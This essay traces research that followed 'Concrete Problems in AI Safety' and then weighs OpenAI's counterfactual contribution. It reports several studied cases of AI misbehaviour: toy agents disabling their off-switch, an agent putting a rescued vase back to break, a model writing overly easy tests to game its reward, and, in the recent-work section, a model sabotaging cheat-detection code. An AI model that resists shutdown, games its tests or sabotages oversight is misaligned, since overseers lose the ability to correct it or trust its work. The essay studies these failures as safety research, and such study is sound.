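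*Concrete Problems* had warned that an agent would resist changes made by others if the baseline was its starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Because eating the dish is irreversible, an agent with this baseline took it off the belt to stop the customer from eating it.

Comparing the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted prevents such interference, but creates a problem that Concrete Problems in AI Safety had not described. In another test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase that was about to fall off a belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so leaving it intact counted as a departure from the baseline. The agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

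The remedy is a "stepwise" baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized once for moving the vase and gains nothing by undoing the rescue. The designer also has to account for delayed effects, because an agent that places a vase on a belt causes no visible damage until several steps later.

Relative reachability with the stepwise baseline did well in the sushi, vase and box worlds. However, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 out of 1 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world. Badly designed penalties had caused the failures in those two worlds. The box world was the only one where a penalty prevented harm that an agent without one would cause.

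Krakovna and colleagues did not claim to have solved the problem. Their exact method compares every pair of states, which is impossible outside tiny worlds, and it needs a simulator to predict the results of inaction. Inaction can also be a poor standard for comparison. If a car on a winding road would crash without steering, an agent that spills coffee in it receives no penalty, because the crash would have spilled the coffee anyway.

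### Attainable utility preservation

In *Conservative Agency* (2019), Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, at Oregon State University and Berkeley, also built directly on *Concrete Problems*. They quoted its passage on objectives that express indifference to the rest of the environment, but rejected its idea of penalising empowerment because the result depends too much on how the designer represents the agent's actions.

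Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent some auxiliary goals and penalises it for changing how well it could pursue them. If Qᵢ is the most the agent could expect to earn from auxiliary goal i, its adjusted reward for an action is:

adjusted reward = reward − λ × (Σ |Qᵢ after acting − Qᵢ after doing nothing| / Σ Qᵢ after doing nothing)

The designer chooses λ, and a higher value makes the agent more cautious. Suppose a robot earns 1 point by taking a shortcut through a vase. If it did nothing, it could earn 10 points from one auxiliary goal and 5 from another. Breaking the vase reduces the first to 4 and does not affect the second, a change of 6 out of 15, or 0.4. With λ at 0.67, the shortcut is worth 0.73. If a longer route earns 0.95 and affects neither goal, the robot will take the longer route.

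The auxiliary goals need not involve vases. Turner and colleagues generated them at random and found that five were enough in one of their tests. They reasoned that many goals depend on the same abilities, so a robot wedged in a corner can achieve very few of them. This explanation is plausible, but random goals may cover what matters more easily in a small grid than in an office.

The researchers compared AUP with relative reachability and with ordinary RL in five small worlds.

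| Test | Ordinary RL | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a box out of a corner | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Avoid bumping into a person | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Leave the off-switch working | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Rescue a vase without putting it back | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Let a pallet reach a person | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Relative reachability failed to deter an agent from disabling its off-switch because it penalised only losses of reachable states. An agent that prevents its own shutdown keeps more states within reach, so it incurs no penalty. AUP also penalises gains, and staying switched on is a large gain compared with being off.

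The vase result is weaker evidence about the underlying idea, because Turner and colleagues had tested relative reachability with the older inaction baseline. They expected it to pass all five tests if it used their stepwise baseline and also counted gains. Krakovna and colleagues later adopted the stepwise baseline in a revised version of their paper, credited Turner's group for it, and found that both measures worked well with it in their own main tests.

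AUP can also fail. The version that passed every test had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead, but a simpler version, which compared only the next step, disabled the off-switch. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives one point for every step the agent stays on, with each future step worth 0.4% less than the one before. Staying on forever is then worth 250 points. If the agent does nothing now, it can still disable the switch on the next step and keep 249. The simpler version therefore calculates a difference of only 1 point between disabling the switch now and doing nothing, when the real choice is between 250 points and shutdown.

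Penalising gains also discourages an agent from making useful changes. If λ is above 1, the agent in these tests never finishes its task, because finishing ends its ability to pursue any auxiliary goal and the penalty for that outweighs the reward.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

University researchers published work on distributional shift within four months of *Concrete Problems*. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), by Hendrycks at Berkeley and Gimpel at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, cites *Concrete Problems* twice in its introduction, for the danger of silent failures and the importance of estimating when a model is wrong. Its method does not come from *Concrete Problems*.

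A classifier assigns a probability to each possible label, and Hendrycks and Gimpel used the highest probability as a measure of how familiar an input is. If that probability is low, the system can flag the input for a person to check.

The probability a network gives for its answer can be badly misleading. A network that recognised handwritten digits was 91% confident on average when it was shown random noise. But it was usually even more confident about real digits. When a random digit was compared with a random piece of noise, the network had higher confidence in the digit about 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

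By the same measure, a classifier of everyday objects separated its usual images from pictures of scenes 95% of the time. The figure was 98% to 100% for speech with background noise, and 85% for Chinese speech given to a system trained on English. These speech tests resemble the experiment that *Concrete Problems* proposed, though Hendrycks and Gimpel did not present them that way.

The method did worst when the change was subtle. A program that had learned grammar from newspapers could tell words in blogs from words in newspapers only 61% of the time. This weakness matters in practice because people checking the data are also most likely to miss unfamiliar data that look familiar.

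Hendrycks and Gimpel wanted others to beat their baseline, and they beat it themselves in one speech test by training an extra network to recognise artificially distorted recordings. This raised the average score from 80% to 97%. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) reported a larger improvement on images. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted fell from 34.7% to 4.3%.

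Yet *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes the simple method as still not easy to beat in general use. It traces the term "out-of-distribution detection" to the paper that introduced the method.

### Confidence under distributional shift

Besides detecting strange inputs, a system should become less confident as its accuracy falls. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) tested whether existing methods achieved this. The researchers, who worked at Google Research and DeepMind, cited *Concrete Problems* once, for the claim that safe deployment requires robustness to distribution shift. *Concrete Problems* had cited earlier work by one of them, D. Sculley.

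The researchers trained image classifiers on ordinary pictures and tested them on distorted ones, using 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths. They also tested models on text, bacterial DNA, and 37 million examples of online advertising data. One of their measures was calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If a system is 90% confident about each of 100 images and gets 70 right, the gap is 20 percentage points.

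The next table gives the calibration error for four methods on two image collections, CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet. The "bad case" is the error that a quarter of the distortions reached or exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, bad case | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, bad case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
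| Dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling adjusts a trained network's confidence to match its accuracy on held-out data. It works well when new data resemble the old, but its errors grew sharply as the distortions became stronger. On the advertising data, it made the predicted probabilities worse. This is an example of the brittle contract that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had described.

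Dropout switches off random parts of the network and averages several predictions. An ensemble averages the predictions of separately trained networks, which tend to disagree about unfamiliar inputs. Ensembles did best on most measures. Five networks gave most of the benefit of ten, but they need about five times as much computation to run as one.

All the methods became less accurate as the shift increased, and their confidence estimates became less reliable. In the DNA test, which mixed familiar bacteria with unfamiliar ones, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence was at least 90%.

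### Learning to undo mistakes

Google Brain's work on safe exploration began with a practical problem in robotics. A robot learns by attempting a task many times, and somebody usually has to reset everything between attempts. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) had the robot learn to do the resetting itself. Its co-authors came from Google Brain, Cambridge, Berkeley and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

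The agent learns two policies at once, one for the task and one for returning to the start. It also learns to estimate how likely it is to return successfully. If the next action would make that estimate too low, the agent abandons the attempt and goes back. For example, a robot pushing a cup towards the edge of a table could stop while it can still retrieve the cup.

Eysenbach and colleagues found in experiments that the method could greatly reduce how often a person had to step in and how many irreversible mistakes occurred. They do not mention *Concrete Problems* in their abstract, and the idea goes back to Moldovan and Abbeel's work on reversible actions. The shared subject is therefore weak evidence that the 2016 paper influenced their work.

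Unlike OpenAI's Safety Gym, this approach needs no list of unsafe acts, because it treats irreversible acts as unsafe. But it can miss harms that are reversible and block tasks that require irreversible steps. As Krakovna and colleagues pointed out, an agent that must always be able to restore its starting state could never break eggs to make an omelette. The agent also has to learn which mistakes it can undo, so its estimates may be poor early in training, when they matter most.

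### A successor agenda

Five years after *Concrete Problems*, Schulman and Steinhardt joined Dan Hendrycks and Nicholas Carlini to write a new list of research problems, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021). Hendrycks and Steinhardt were at Berkeley, Carlini at Google and Schulman at OpenAI, so OpenAI again had one author among several. The new paper cites *Concrete Problems*. Both papers also had ties to Open Philanthropy, which supported Hendrycks through a fellowship.

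"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" groups its problems under robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Distributional shift, from "Concrete Problems", reappears under robustness, which includes coping with rare and extreme events, and under monitoring, which includes detecting unfamiliar inputs. Reward hacking reappears under alignment, as the danger that a strong system will exploit an imperfect measure of what people want.

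"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) dropped the cleaning robot and no longer gave safe exploration and scalable oversight their own headings. By then, large models trained on text and images seemed more pressing than agents that learn by trial and error. The new topics included deliberate attacks on models, hidden functions planted in them, and the use of machine learning to defend computer networks and improve institutional decisions. The 2016 paper had set such security questions aside.

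### Recent work on side effects, oversight and reward hacking

Researchers are still developing the side-effect penalties of 2018 and 2019. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) starts from AUP and replaces its auxiliary goals with any scoring function a designer chooses. It also addresses the awkward choice of λ, which Turner's group had fixed in advance, by adjusting λ as the system runs. To do this it uses conformal methods, which are statistical techniques that turn past errors into guarantees about future ones.

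Suppose people will accept a bad outcome 5% of the time. A simple version of such a rule raises λ by 0.95 after each bad outcome and lowers it by 0.05 after each good one. Over 100 decisions with five bad outcomes, the changes cancel out. If there are more bad outcomes, λ rises overall and the system becomes more cautious. This resembles the automatic penalties in Safety Gym, but the 2026 method comes with a guarantee about the long-run rate of bad outcomes. The guarantee is useful for frequent, minor harms, but less so if one of the permitted 5% could be a catastrophe. Somebody also still has to recognise bad outcomes when they happen.

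Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested OpenAI's debate proposal for scalable oversight in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024). Weaker language models judged arguments between stronger ones. Debate worked better than a single adviser model that might be arguing for the wrong answer. It also worked better than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, but results on other tasks were mixed. The judges were models, so the study is only indirect evidence about human judges.

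Google DeepMind has also worked on reward hacking that takes several steps. In *MONA* (2025), Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues studied a model that first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. With ordinary RL, it can learn to write tests that are too easy. Their method rewards each step according to how useful it seems to an overseer, and later success does not increase the reward for earlier steps, so the model has no incentive to set up a trick in advance. However, the model may miss good plans that the overseer does not understand, and it can still cheat within a single step.

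There is also more reason to worry about reward hacking than there was in 2016. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating was possible (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, 2025). The model learned to cheat, and its behaviour elsewhere also became worse. When they asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely prevented the wider effects, although it still cheated. The 2016 example of a robot that hid messes involved cheating on only one task, but this result suggests that a system that learns one kind of cheating may become less trustworthy in general.

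OpenAI's work was strongest on scalable oversight and reward hacking, while most of the progress on side effects and distributional shift came from elsewhere.

| Problem | Leading follow-up outside OpenAI | Institution | Connection to *Concrete Problems* | OpenAI's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Krakovna and colleagues; Turner and colleagues | DeepMind; Oregon State and Berkeley | Both build on it | Fragile vases in Safety Gym |
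| Reward hacking | Leike and colleagues; Farquhar and colleagues | DeepMind | The 2017 tests cite OpenAI's boat race | Boat race, reward model limits, monitoring of reasoning |
| Scalable oversight | Kenton and colleagues | Google DeepMind | Indirect, through debate | Preference learning with DeepMind, debate, amplification |
| Safe exploration | Eysenbach and colleagues | Google Brain, Cambridge, Max Planck and Berkeley | Same subject; older roots | Safety Gym |
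| Distributional shift | Hendrycks and Gimpel; Ovadia and colleagues | Berkeley and Toyota Technological Institute; Google Research and DeepMind | Both cite it as motivation | Experiments planned for Universe |

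## How much would have happened without OpenAI

Researchers at Google, DeepMind and several universities worked on most of the five problems without OpenAI's help, so a good deal of safety research would still have happened without OpenAI. The evidence can't establish how much, but it can make some estimates more plausible than others.

The counterfactual here is that the dinner in the summer of 2015 led to nothing and nobody launched a laboratory that December. It still includes the authors' friendships, Steinhardt's essay, Christiano's grant, Google Brain and DeepMind, which all existed by then. It also assumes that Google and DeepMind would have made the same plans without a new competitor. That assumption is fair for the spring of 2016 but gets weaker with every later year, because laboratories react to each other.

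### The paper itself

Without OpenAI, Schulman would probably have been at Berkeley, where he was publishing in mid-2015, or at DeepMind, which had offered him a job by February 2016. He could still have joined the paper from Berkeley through the same circle of friends, but the title page would have listed three institutions instead of four. If he had joined from DeepMind, there would still have been four, two of them belonging to Google. Either way, the paper would have had no author from a laboratory outside Google and the universities. Concrete Problems in AI Safety might have looked less persuasive as a result, but its content would have changed little.

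Amodei would still have worked beside Olah at Google. Sutskever would probably have been there too, and he could have given his detailed comments as a colleague. Christiano would still have had his grant, but he would not have spent time at OpenAI that spring. He might have written less about semi-supervised RL, or written about it later, though he already had the underlying idea.

This alternative assumes that Schulman would have agreed to join, which is a guess because nobody has explained how he came to do so. It also assumes that OpenAI's launch did not prompt the paper. Amodei and Olah probably started their list within months of the launch, and they may have noticed that OpenAI's announcement named no research problems. But neither has said so, and the reasons Amodei gave have nothing to do with OpenAI. The framing would most likely have been the same.

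### Reception and later fame

Without OpenAI, Google's blog post would still have appeared, and most headlines were about Google. Etzioni's qualified praise and Karnofsky's recommendation did not depend on OpenAI. The paper would have lost little: OpenAI's announcement, the Dice article that started from it, and some mentions of Musk.

The paper's later fame is harder to separate from OpenAI. Researchers who needed a reference for reward hacking would have cited it anyway. But some readers now find it because Amodei runs Anthropic or because Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and both men reached those positions through OpenAI. If Amodei had stayed at Google Brain, fewer people outside the field might remember the paper he wrote there in 2016.

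### The research that followed

OpenAI probably made its largest difference after publication. Without it, Amodei might have stayed at Google Brain or moved to DeepMind. Christiano finished his doctorate in 2017 (Filan 2021) and could then have joined either laboratory or a university. DeepMind would have suited both men's interests. Amodei told Wiblin in July 2017 that DeepMind had its own safety team and that its views of AI and safety were very similar to OpenAI's. Three of the six people who wrote that year's paper on human preferences already worked at DeepMind.

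DeepMind could therefore have produced something like the Atari and backflip experiments, perhaps a year or two later. The best evidence for a delay comes from Christiano's *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He recalled that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. He had considered using only synthetic feedback himself, until his manager, Amodei, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing. They could have had that conversation at another laboratory only if both had joined it, and they lived in California while DeepMind was in London.

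Research on language models needed more support from an employer. In mid-2017, Alec Radford, OpenAI's leading researcher on language models, helped Christiano build a prototype with an older kind of neural network, but the prototype did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined at about that time, was more convinced that language was the right subject. In 2018 he started a larger team, which had to build a lot of software for large models before it finished its first project in 2019. Christiano later estimated that his original schedule had been about 2.5 times too optimistic.

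A university group would have struggled to last that long without large models of its own. Google could have afforded the work, and its researchers had invented the transformer, the type of network that GPT-2 used. But Google might not have chosen to do the work as early, so OpenAI's absence might have delayed it by several years.

The same reasoning applies to Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant. Without OpenAI, the money would have been available for other uses, perhaps similar work at universities, so even the part that helped OpenAI's safety team was not entirely a net gain for the field.

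### Credit for the people

If the same few people would have done similar work anywhere, they should get the credit, not their employer. They had several of the main ideas before they joined OpenAI, as Christiano's and Steinhardt's writings from 2015 show. But turning ideas on a blog into working methods took much more work, and some of the people who did it at OpenAI, including Irving, did not co-write the 2016 paper.

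*Concrete Problems* was also written mostly outside OpenAI, but that concerns only the paper, not work on the problems it describes. Google may have been a good place to list the problems but a worse place to work on them.

Some of them then took the programme to Anthropic, which seven people left OpenAI together to start in early 2021. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Daniela Amodei listed *Concrete Problems* among the safety research that members of the group had done together at different organisations. Dario Amodei added the work on human preferences. He said they had been making a "focused bet" on safety and larger models inside a larger organisation, and wanted an organisation in which every strategic decision served that bet. If the researchers could take the programme with them, OpenAI seems to have housed it more than created it.

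The departures are weaker evidence than they first appear. Only two of the paper's six authors, Amodei and Olah, were among Anthropic's founders. Christiano left OpenAI at about the same time but returned to theoretical work, and Schulman stayed for more than three years afterward. The research also continued at OpenAI after the departures. Jan Leike, who had worked on the preference paper at DeepMind, took over Christiano's team, and OpenAI published InstructGPT in 2022. Anthropic's founders also took with them experience they had gained at OpenAI, including their work on GPT-3.

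One co-founder's memories in the Anthropic conversation support both sides. They went to OpenAI because it was a non-profit where one could focus on safety, but came to feel that it was no longer such a good fit. Even so, they were reluctant to leave, doubted that the world needed another AI laboratory, and argued for a non-profit instead of a company. OpenAI had evidently offered them something valuable for a time.

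### Credit for the institution

Amodei and Christiano needed RL researchers as colleagues to test their ideas, and OpenAI brought such researchers together. But DeepMind had a larger RL team.

OpenAI also gave its safety researchers paid time and computers, which let Irving's team work with large language models while colleagues were still developing them. This is a strong argument that OpenAI made a difference if the researchers would otherwise have worked at a university, but a much weaker one if they would have worked at Google, which could easily have paid for both.

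OpenAI's founding gave DeepMind a new laboratory to work with, and in 2017 the two were sharing safety research and hoped to avoid a race to deploy unsafe systems. But if Amodei and Christiano had joined DeepMind, they could have worked with Leike and Legg as colleagues. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *How to think about and deal with OpenAI* objected more broadly that OpenAI's founding had given the world two leading laboratories instead of one, and that two are harder to coordinate. On this view, the cooperation only partly repaired a problem that OpenAI had created.

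OpenAI may have mattered most to people other laboratories would have overlooked. One co-founder in the Anthropic conversation, probably Tom Brown, who co-wrote the preference paper, wanted to help with safety in 2016. He had worked at start-ups and did not think he was good enough at mathematics. Some advisers told him he would have to be excellent at decision theory, and others did not expect any dramatic advance in AI. He joined OpenAI because its staff persuaded him that he could help as an engineer. He did not think there had been such an opportunity before.

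The LessWrong commenter thought OpenAI's safety researchers "probably could have got jobs at DeepMind". That is very plausible for Amodei and Christiano, whose work was already well known, but less so for an engineer whose own advisers had told him he lacked the right skills.

### Why the claims add up to more than the whole

Both cases can be partly right, because two parties can each be necessary for the same result. In an invented example, the people alone produce 60 units of value, OpenAI alone produces none, and together they produce 100. All 100 units would be lost without the people, and 40 would be lost without OpenAI. If each side claims its counterfactual contribution, the claims add up to 140 units, although only 100 exist.

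Counterfactual contributions can also add up to less than the whole. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gave the example of calculus, which Newton and Leibniz both invented. The world would still have calculus if only one of them had invented it, so each has a counterfactual contribution of zero.

Sempere prefers the Shapley value, a formula from game theory whose shares always add up to the total. Each party's share is the average of what it adds when it joins, taken over every possible order of joining.

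| Order of joining | Added by the people | Added by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People, then OpenAI | 60 | 40 |
| OpenAI, then people | 100 | 0 |
| Average | 80 | 20 |

The people therefore receive 80 units of credit and OpenAI receives 20. Under this method, nobody can get more credit by joining late and claiming that the whole result depended on them.

This result depends mostly on the figure of 60. OpenAI's share is half of what it adds to the people's work, so it would receive 5 if they could have produced 90 units alone, and 40 if they could have produced only 20. Nobody knows how much they would have produced alone, and the formula can only divide the credit once that amount is given.

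The shares also change with the list of parties.

| Version of the example | People | OpenAI | DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group of people, one OpenAI | 80 | 20 | |
| Two researchers who achieve nothing without each other | 86.7 | 13.3 | |
| Two departments of OpenAI, useful only together | 73.3 | 26.7 | |
| DeepMind could have fully replaced OpenAI | 86.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

Counting the people or OpenAI as two parties instead of one changes the credit, even though the work is the same. Sempere found the same problem in a hypothetical vaccination campaign. A charity that sends reminders spends $0.40 per vaccination credited to it if the government counts as one party, but $2.20 if the government counts as ten agencies.

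If DeepMind is treated as a full replacement, removing OpenAI would lose nothing, yet OpenAI still receives some credit, as Newton and Leibniz each would for calculus. A counterfactual contribution is therefore different from a fair share of the credit. Someone deciding whether to found a laboratory needs to know the counterfactual contribution, while a historian dividing credit for work already done may prefer a method that does not give everyone zero.

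Credit also depends on scarcity. If one employer has three equally good applicants for a job, Sempere's method gives the employer 75% of the credit and each applicant about 8%. If three laboratories want the same researcher, the researcher gets 75%. In 2016 Christiano was more like that researcher, because few people had his ideas and several laboratories could have hired him. The engineer who had found no other opening was more like one of the three applicants.

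It may be wrong to count in units at all. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, warned that common methods of assessing charities rely on an assumption about the size of benefits that is false in many contexts. It can be false in research. A team that is one engineer short may produce nothing, so its next hire will seem to have produced everything. No formula for sharing value can show whether the value was positive, which critics of OpenAI dispute.

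### Judgements on the founding of OpenAI

The LessWrong discussion began with a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky that OpenAI's launch had done enormous harm, more than enough to outweigh anything else its founders had achieved. A commenter who shared his concern blamed OpenAI for encouraging the belief that everyone should have access to AI research, and for publishing results that drew competitors into the field. Others doubted that laboratories would have cooperated much better without OpenAI. One reply pointed out that DeepMind had far more resources. If DeepMind had built GPT-3 first, the world might have had less time between seeing what was coming and having to deal with it.

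*My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) is on balance supportive of OpenAI, partly because the company's charter led its staff and the public to demand certain standards of it, and says that people were vilifying the company too much.

Musk, who had backed OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, came to think the plan had backfired. In an interview with *The Economist* in July 2026, he said that the founding of OpenAI, and Anthropic's later split from it, had sped up the race, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI*. "All roads lead to acceleration of AI", he said, as quoted in MyJoyOnline's *'Let's enjoy the ride' says Elon Musk, as AI fears mount*. Musk owns a rival company and had recently lost a lawsuit against OpenAI, but he was also criticising his own decision to back it.

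These judgements are about OpenAI as a whole. They have little bearing on the 2016 paper, which would probably have existed without OpenAI, but they affect how to value the research that followed it.

### Whether the safety researchers sped up AI

Some critics argue that the safety researchers themselves hastened the dangerous systems they feared, because RLHF made language models more useful and profitable. Amodei had anticipated something like this in 2017, when he told Wiblin that he was not trying to slow AI down and that his work might, if anything, speed it up, though probably only a little.

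In a fuller reply in 2023, Christiano said that other methods, such as having a model imitate good answers, worked nearly as well as RLHF, and that companies would have adopted RLHF once it became valuable to them. His "wild" guess was that all his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including on early language models, had brought powerful AI a few days closer. He also argued that researchers had to fix simple problems before they could study harder ones, and that many proposals for overseeing stronger systems, including debate, build on RLHF.

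A commenter on Christiano's post found this hard to believe so soon after the release of ChatGPT, whose main advantage over GPT-3 was, in the commenter's view, RLHF. The commenter estimated that ChatGPT had increased investment in AI by about $10 billion. Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mostly because of a convenient chat window, easy access and earlier progress that the public had not noticed. They agreed to compare the $10 billion with all spending on AI, which the commenter put at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, making the increase 2% to 5%. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, and the commenter guessed eight to sixteen, but neither had a way to measure it.

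They also disagreed about who else would have used RLHF. Christiano believed that Schulman's team had built ChatGPT and would have found RLHF or something equally good without Christiano's help. The commenter did not accept Schulman as an independent example, because Schulman cared about safety too, and wanted an example from a laboratory with no such connection. Even if Christiano was right, Schulman was at OpenAI, so his example does not show that anyone could have found RLHF or an equivalent without OpenAI.

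Christiano found a different criticism stronger, that people worried about safety had helped to train large language models. The journalist Karen Hao has reported that Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer, and urged OpenAI to build the model as fast as possible but not release it immediately. In his 2022 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Amodei compared large models to infrastructure, and said what people built on them determined whether the result was safe. He also thought researchers needed large models because new abilities can appear suddenly. A model with five billion parameters might always fail to add two three-digit numbers, while one with a hundred billion might succeed 70% or 80% of the time.

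That is a good reason to study large models, but it does not resolve the complaint about speed. Seeing infrastructure work encourages competitors to build their own, and they may not use it for safety research.

If others would soon have developed RLHF, as Christiano argued in his defence, then OpenAI's safety researchers deserve little blame for speeding up AI, but also little credit for the method's benefits. The commenter recalled that people who defended the work had often said it might not happen without them. Christiano replied that he had always expected somebody to do it, and that doing it sooner helped because researchers could then start on the next problem. But he conceded that most of the follow-up work had not gone well with GPT-3 and seemed to succeed only with later models. Researchers could perhaps have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent those years on something else.
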